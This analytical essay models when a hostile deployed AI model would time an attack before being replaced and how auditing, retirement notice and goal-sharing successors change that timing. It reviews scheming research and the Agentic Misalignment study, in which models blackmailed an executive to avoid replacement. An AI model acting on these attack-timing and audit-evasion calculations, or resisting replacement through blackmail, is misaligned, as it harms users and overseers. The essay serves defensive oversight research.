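The paper applies the model to four cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, depended on four undisclosed software flaws, so Axelrod and Iliev infer that its persistence was low. It was also hidden well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. Low persistence and high stealth are both reasons to attack early. Their example of bad timing is China's halt of rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China controlled 97% of world exports and could probably have kept that power for years, but after the halt other countries invested in their own production. The cases are useful illustrations of the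 model but weak tests of it, because Axelrod and Iliev judged stealth and persistence after the events.

### How replacement lowers the threshold

Persistence is the chance that a deployed AI model will still be in service at its next opportunity to attack if it waits, and stealth is the same chance if it attacks now. If nobody would ever notice an attack, the two are equal and the model has no reason to wait. Timing matters most for a conspicuous attack that would get the model withdrawn whether or not it succeeded.

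Suppose, then, that the model can attack only once (S = 0) and does not otherwise discount the future (w = 1). The stakes of each opportunity are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best threshold equals the value of waiting, PV, and substituting this into the formula gives V = (1 + T²)/2. The threshold is therefore

T = [1 − √(1 − P²)]/P.

| Chance of lasting to the next opportunity | Threshold | Chance of attacking before replacement | Average opportunity used | Expected harm |
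|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 94% | 7th | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 86% | 2nd | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 85% | 1st | 0.54 |

A model that expects to be replaced soon accepts smaller opportunities and takes them earlier. If models stay in service for 15 months on average, the three rows correspond to an opportunity about every five days, six weeks, and seven or eight months.

An AI model's persistence is low by the standards of cyber conflict. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two major web browsers were independently rediscovered within three years. Few of the AI models in service today will last that long. Axelrod and Iliev also predict that a busier market in undisclosed flaws would lower persistence and lead attackers to use their methods sooner. Faster releases of new AI models would have the same effect on a hostile model.

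Quick replacement reduces the harm from each model but not necessarily the total. A single hostile model with survival odds of 0.99 does 0.88 units of harm on average. Ten hostile models in succession, each with survival odds of 0.9, do 7.0 units in total if the developer deploys the next one after each attack.

Telling the model its retirement date changes the timing of its attack again. If it knows that it will get exactly ten opportunities, it starts with a threshold of 0.85, which falls to 0.5 when two opportunities remain. On the last one, it attacks whatever the stakes. Its expected harm is 0.86, compared with 0.70 if retirement comes at random after the same average number of opportunities. Longer notice helps customers move their software, but it would also help a hostile model that learned of it.

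Auditing every opportunity with the same probability does not affect the threshold, because it reduces the expected gain from every attack by the same proportion. The defender can do better by concentrating on large opportunities. If she audits each opportunity with stakes s above 0.5 with probability 1 − 0.5/s, and ignores the rest, the model's expected gain from any attack is at most 0.5. This requires auditing about 15% of all opportunities. If she spread the same number of audits evenly, a model with survival odds of 0.99 could still expect to gain 0.74. The limit of 0.5 holds whatever the model believes about its retirement, but the defender must be able to recognise large opportunities when they arise.

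That may not be easy before anything has gone wrong. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging your vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes. A clean record on routine work is therefore weak evidence about a model with a threshold of 0.87.

### Paulson and Griffin's alternative

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the model defines the stakes too vaguely and treats each period's stakes as independent of the last. They add that it omits the losses an attacker may suffer when the attack is discovered, such as damage to diplomatic relations. In their alternative, the attacker chooses a date rather than a threshold, and the value of an attack includes both the gains while it stays hidden and the losses after it is discovered.

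If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the paper proves that the attacker should attack at once or never, because waiting only reduces the chance that the method still works. If the later losses outweigh the gains, never attacking is better.

They also simulate gains that rise or fall at random from one period to the next. Over ten periods, the best date was usually the last one when the gain changed in steps of 5, but soon after the start when the steps were 50. This result is hard to use because they picked the best date in each simulation after seeing how the gains had developed, which a real attacker could not do.

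The complaint about independent stakes applies to AI. If a developer gives a model more access as trust in it grows, later opportunities to attack will probably be better than current ones, so a hostile model has more reason to wait. However, the developer may give the extra access to the model's successor instead.

### Whether the successor shares the model's goals

So far, replacement has meant that the old model loses its chance. If the successor wants the same things, the old model can leave the attack to it. Let g be the probability that each new model shares the goals of the one before and gets similar opportunities. From the old model's point of view, the chance that somebody can use the next opportunity is no longer P but

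P + (1 − P)g.

With P = 0.5 and g = 0.9, this is 0.95, and the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.72. A model that will probably be replaced before the next opportunity therefore has nearly as much reason to wait as one that expects to stay. If the successor is also more capable, waiting is even more attractive.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* is the most detailed treatment of whether goals would last in this way. It examines whether a model might behave well during training in order to gain power later. This makes sense only if the model cares about what happens after training, good behaviour protects its goals from further changes, and the model has a reasonable prospect of gaining power later. Carlsmith questions whether good behaviour would protect the model's goals, because training might keep changing them anyway. He still put the probability of such scheming at about 25% for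 advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

He also discusses how scheming could be worthwhile for a model even if its own goals did not survive. Different models might end up with similar goals by default, or models with different goals might cooperate against humans and share the gains.

In the audit game the weights are fixed, so good behaviour during deployment does not protect the old model's goals in a separately trained successor. The probability g depends mainly on the developer, and would be higher if the successor started from the same base model or learned from the old model's outputs. Cooperation between models with different goals seems doubtful, because the successor has no obvious reason to keep an agreement once the old model is retired. The old model would also find it hard to check the successor's goals before being replaced.

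### Deals with a model that expects to be replaced

In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider a misaligned AI that is not yet powerful enough to take over and may be replaced by AIs with other goals. It might gain little by waiting, and an open attack would probably fail. It might therefore agree to reveal its misalignment or do honest work on safety if the developer promised it something it values in return.

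The threshold equals the value of waiting, so it is also the least the model should accept in such a deal for giving up its later opportunities. With survival odds of 0.99, the developer would have to offer something worth 0.87 times as much as the largest possible attack. With odds of 0.5, 0.27 would be enough, unless the model thought its successor would probably share its goals, in which case the minimum would go back up to 0.72.

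If the developer convinces the model that its successor will have different goals, the model will accept less in a deal, but it will also be more willing to attack if they don't reach one.

Trust is a problem on both sides. The model cannot enforce a promise in court, and because developers routinely test models in invented situations, it could reasonably suspect that the offer was another test. The developer may be unable to tell whether the model is working honestly after the deal. A harmless model might also claim to be misaligned to collect the payment, and a model seeking control of everything might not value anything a developer could responsibly offer. These objections are weaker if the developer asks for evidence she can check, such as the location of a flaw the model has planted.

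Keeping a retired model's weights could help a little, because a promise to a model is worth more if the model may run again. Anthropic has committed to preserving weights long term and hopes to make past models available again. It also acknowledges that retiring models poses risks to safety and to the models' welfare.

### What replacement does to audit evidence

The case for upfront auditing assumed that an early audit protects every later task. Replacement limits that protection to the tasks of the audited model. Suppose that ten models in succession each handle 1,000 of the standard 10,000 tasks, that all of them are hostile and position-blind, and that audits of one say nothing about the next. By the square-root rule with c = 0.01, the defender should audit the first 192 tasks of each:

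| | One model for 10,000 tasks | Ten models, 1,000 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront audits | 607 | about 1,920 |
| Expected successful attacks | 5.7 | 15.4 |
| Total cost | 11.8 | 34.6 |

The number of audits rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the harm rises by a factor of 2.7. If the defender kept to 607 audits in total, about 61 per model, she could expect 56 successful attacks.

The loss is similar for position-aware models. At the best constant audit rate for 1,000 tasks, about 32%, the defender loses 5.3 per model. She therefore loses 53 over ten models, compared with 19 if one model is used throughout. She can still use a falling audit schedule but has to restart it with each new model.

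In reality, audits of one model probably give some evidence about the next. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is a position-blind attacker, and a 50% chance that its successor will inherit its disposition. A successor that doesn't inherit it has its own 10% chance of being hostile. After a clean set of upfront audits, the old model's chance of being hostile falls to 3.9%, and the successor's to 7%. If an audit catches the old model, the successor's chance rises to 55%.

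Catching a model therefore changes the defender's beliefs about its successor much more than a clean record does, partly because she was fairly optimistic to begin with. She should start out auditing the successor of a caught model much more heavily, but a clean record justifies only a small reduction in auditing.

### How alike related models are

The 50% in that example is a guess, and the evidence on how much models inherit is mixed. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model could pick up another's preferences by training on its outputs, even when these were only lists of numbers. This generally happened only when both models came from the same base model. Fine-tuned versions of one base model may therefore share a hidden flaw that a new generation would not have.

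Behaviour can also change a great deal within a model family, as it did between generations of OpenAI's smaller models in Affonso's games. When Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro Preview with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in March 2026, a user complained in another thread on its developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, that the new version was much worse at humour. Such complaints show only that behaviour can change substantially even when the version number changes little.

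Both Anthropic and OpenAI advise customers to test a replacement model before switching to it. OpenAI suggests sending typical requests to both models and comparing the outputs, speed and cost. A defender could similarly give the new model the tasks on which she audited the old one. This would show whether the new model makes the same mistakes, but a hostile model might recognise that it is being tested.

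### When the successor shares the flaw

In the basic game, catching an attack ends the harm. If the defender replaces the caught model with another that has the same flaw, the harm starts again. Under uniform auditing at 1%, each flawed model averages 99 successful attacks before an audit catches it. Over a long deployment, the expected number of successful attacks is 198 if each replacement has a 50% chance of sharing the flaw, and 990 if the chance is 90%. In the standard case, if every replacement shares the flaw, the defender catches about 100 attacks and suffers 9,900, the same as if she had never replaced the model.

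The defender can limit the damage by changing her policy after each catch. If she starts at 1% and doubles the audit rate every time, the expected number of successful attacks never exceeds about 191, even if every successor is hostile. This works because the current audit rate applies to every attack, whichever model makes it. She would be auditing every task after the seventh catch, but long before then she would probably do better to stop using that family of models.

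Catching an attack also gives the developer an example to study. If she finds out what went wrong in training, the next model may not have the flaw. But if she only trains the next model not to repeat the attack she found, it may learn to attack in a way her auditors don't recognise.

### Mayors who cannot run again

There is good evidence that politicians behave worse when they cannot seek another term. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared Brazilian mayors who could still seek re-election with mayors in their second term. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. The comparison used reports from nearly 500 municipalities in a federal program that, since 2003, has selected municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money.

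First-term mayors misappropriated 27% less than second-term mayors. A lottery chose the municipalities, so the auditors could not have singled out second-term mayors they already suspected. The difference was larger where the courts were less likely to punish mayors, which suggests that elections matter most when nothing else restrains a mayor.

Second-term mayors also differ from first-term mayors in other ways. They have had longer to learn how to steal, and voters have chosen them twice. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election and with first-term mayors who had earlier political experience. The difference remained in these comparisons and in close elections, where the incumbent's victory was partly luck.

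The finding supports the argument about deterrence in deployments with a known end. The effect is far smaller than the complete switch in the game, presumably because many mayors have scruples or hope for another office. The study also compares whole terms, so it doesn't show whether corruption rises as the last day approaches.

### Language models told they will be replaced

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, the best-known test of how AI models react to replacement. Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the main version, the new system also had a different goal from the one the researchers had given the model.

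Many models tried to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers also tested a version in which the successor shared the model's goal. A model that cared only about that goal could have left the work to the successor. As expected, blackmail became much less common in some models, but it did not disappear. The models may have put some value on their own survival, or they may have continued the story as its details suggested.

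The story strongly suggests blackmail because it contains a secret, a deadline and few other ways for the model to get what it wants. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation was artificial and that it knew of no similar case in real use. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. This could mean that tests understate the danger, but the model's statements may not reflect what it believed.

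In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on AI scheming in general, comparing it with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals. The criticism about anecdotes applies less to the blackmail study, which counted outcomes over many runs and varied the conditions. The study is more open to the criticism about human traits, because a model's threat in a fictional email exchange does not establish that it has a lasting wish to stay in service.

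In a 2025 follow-up, Francesca Gomez tested ten models on the same scenario in 66,600 runs. Without any countermeasure, the models blackmailed the executive in 38.7% of runs on average. When they could report their concerns to an outside channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to 1.2%. A model facing replacement may therefore do less harm if it has another way to object, at least when the scenario explicitly offers one.

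Anthropic has since reported that its models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, no longer use blackmail in this test. That is encouraging, but the scenario has been public since 2025, and newer models are better at recognising tests.

None of these experiments measured timing. The model had one opportunity and a few hours to use it, so the results can't show whether a model that expected to stay deployed for another year would have waited for a better one. Researchers could test this by varying the time until replacement and the size of the opportunity separately.
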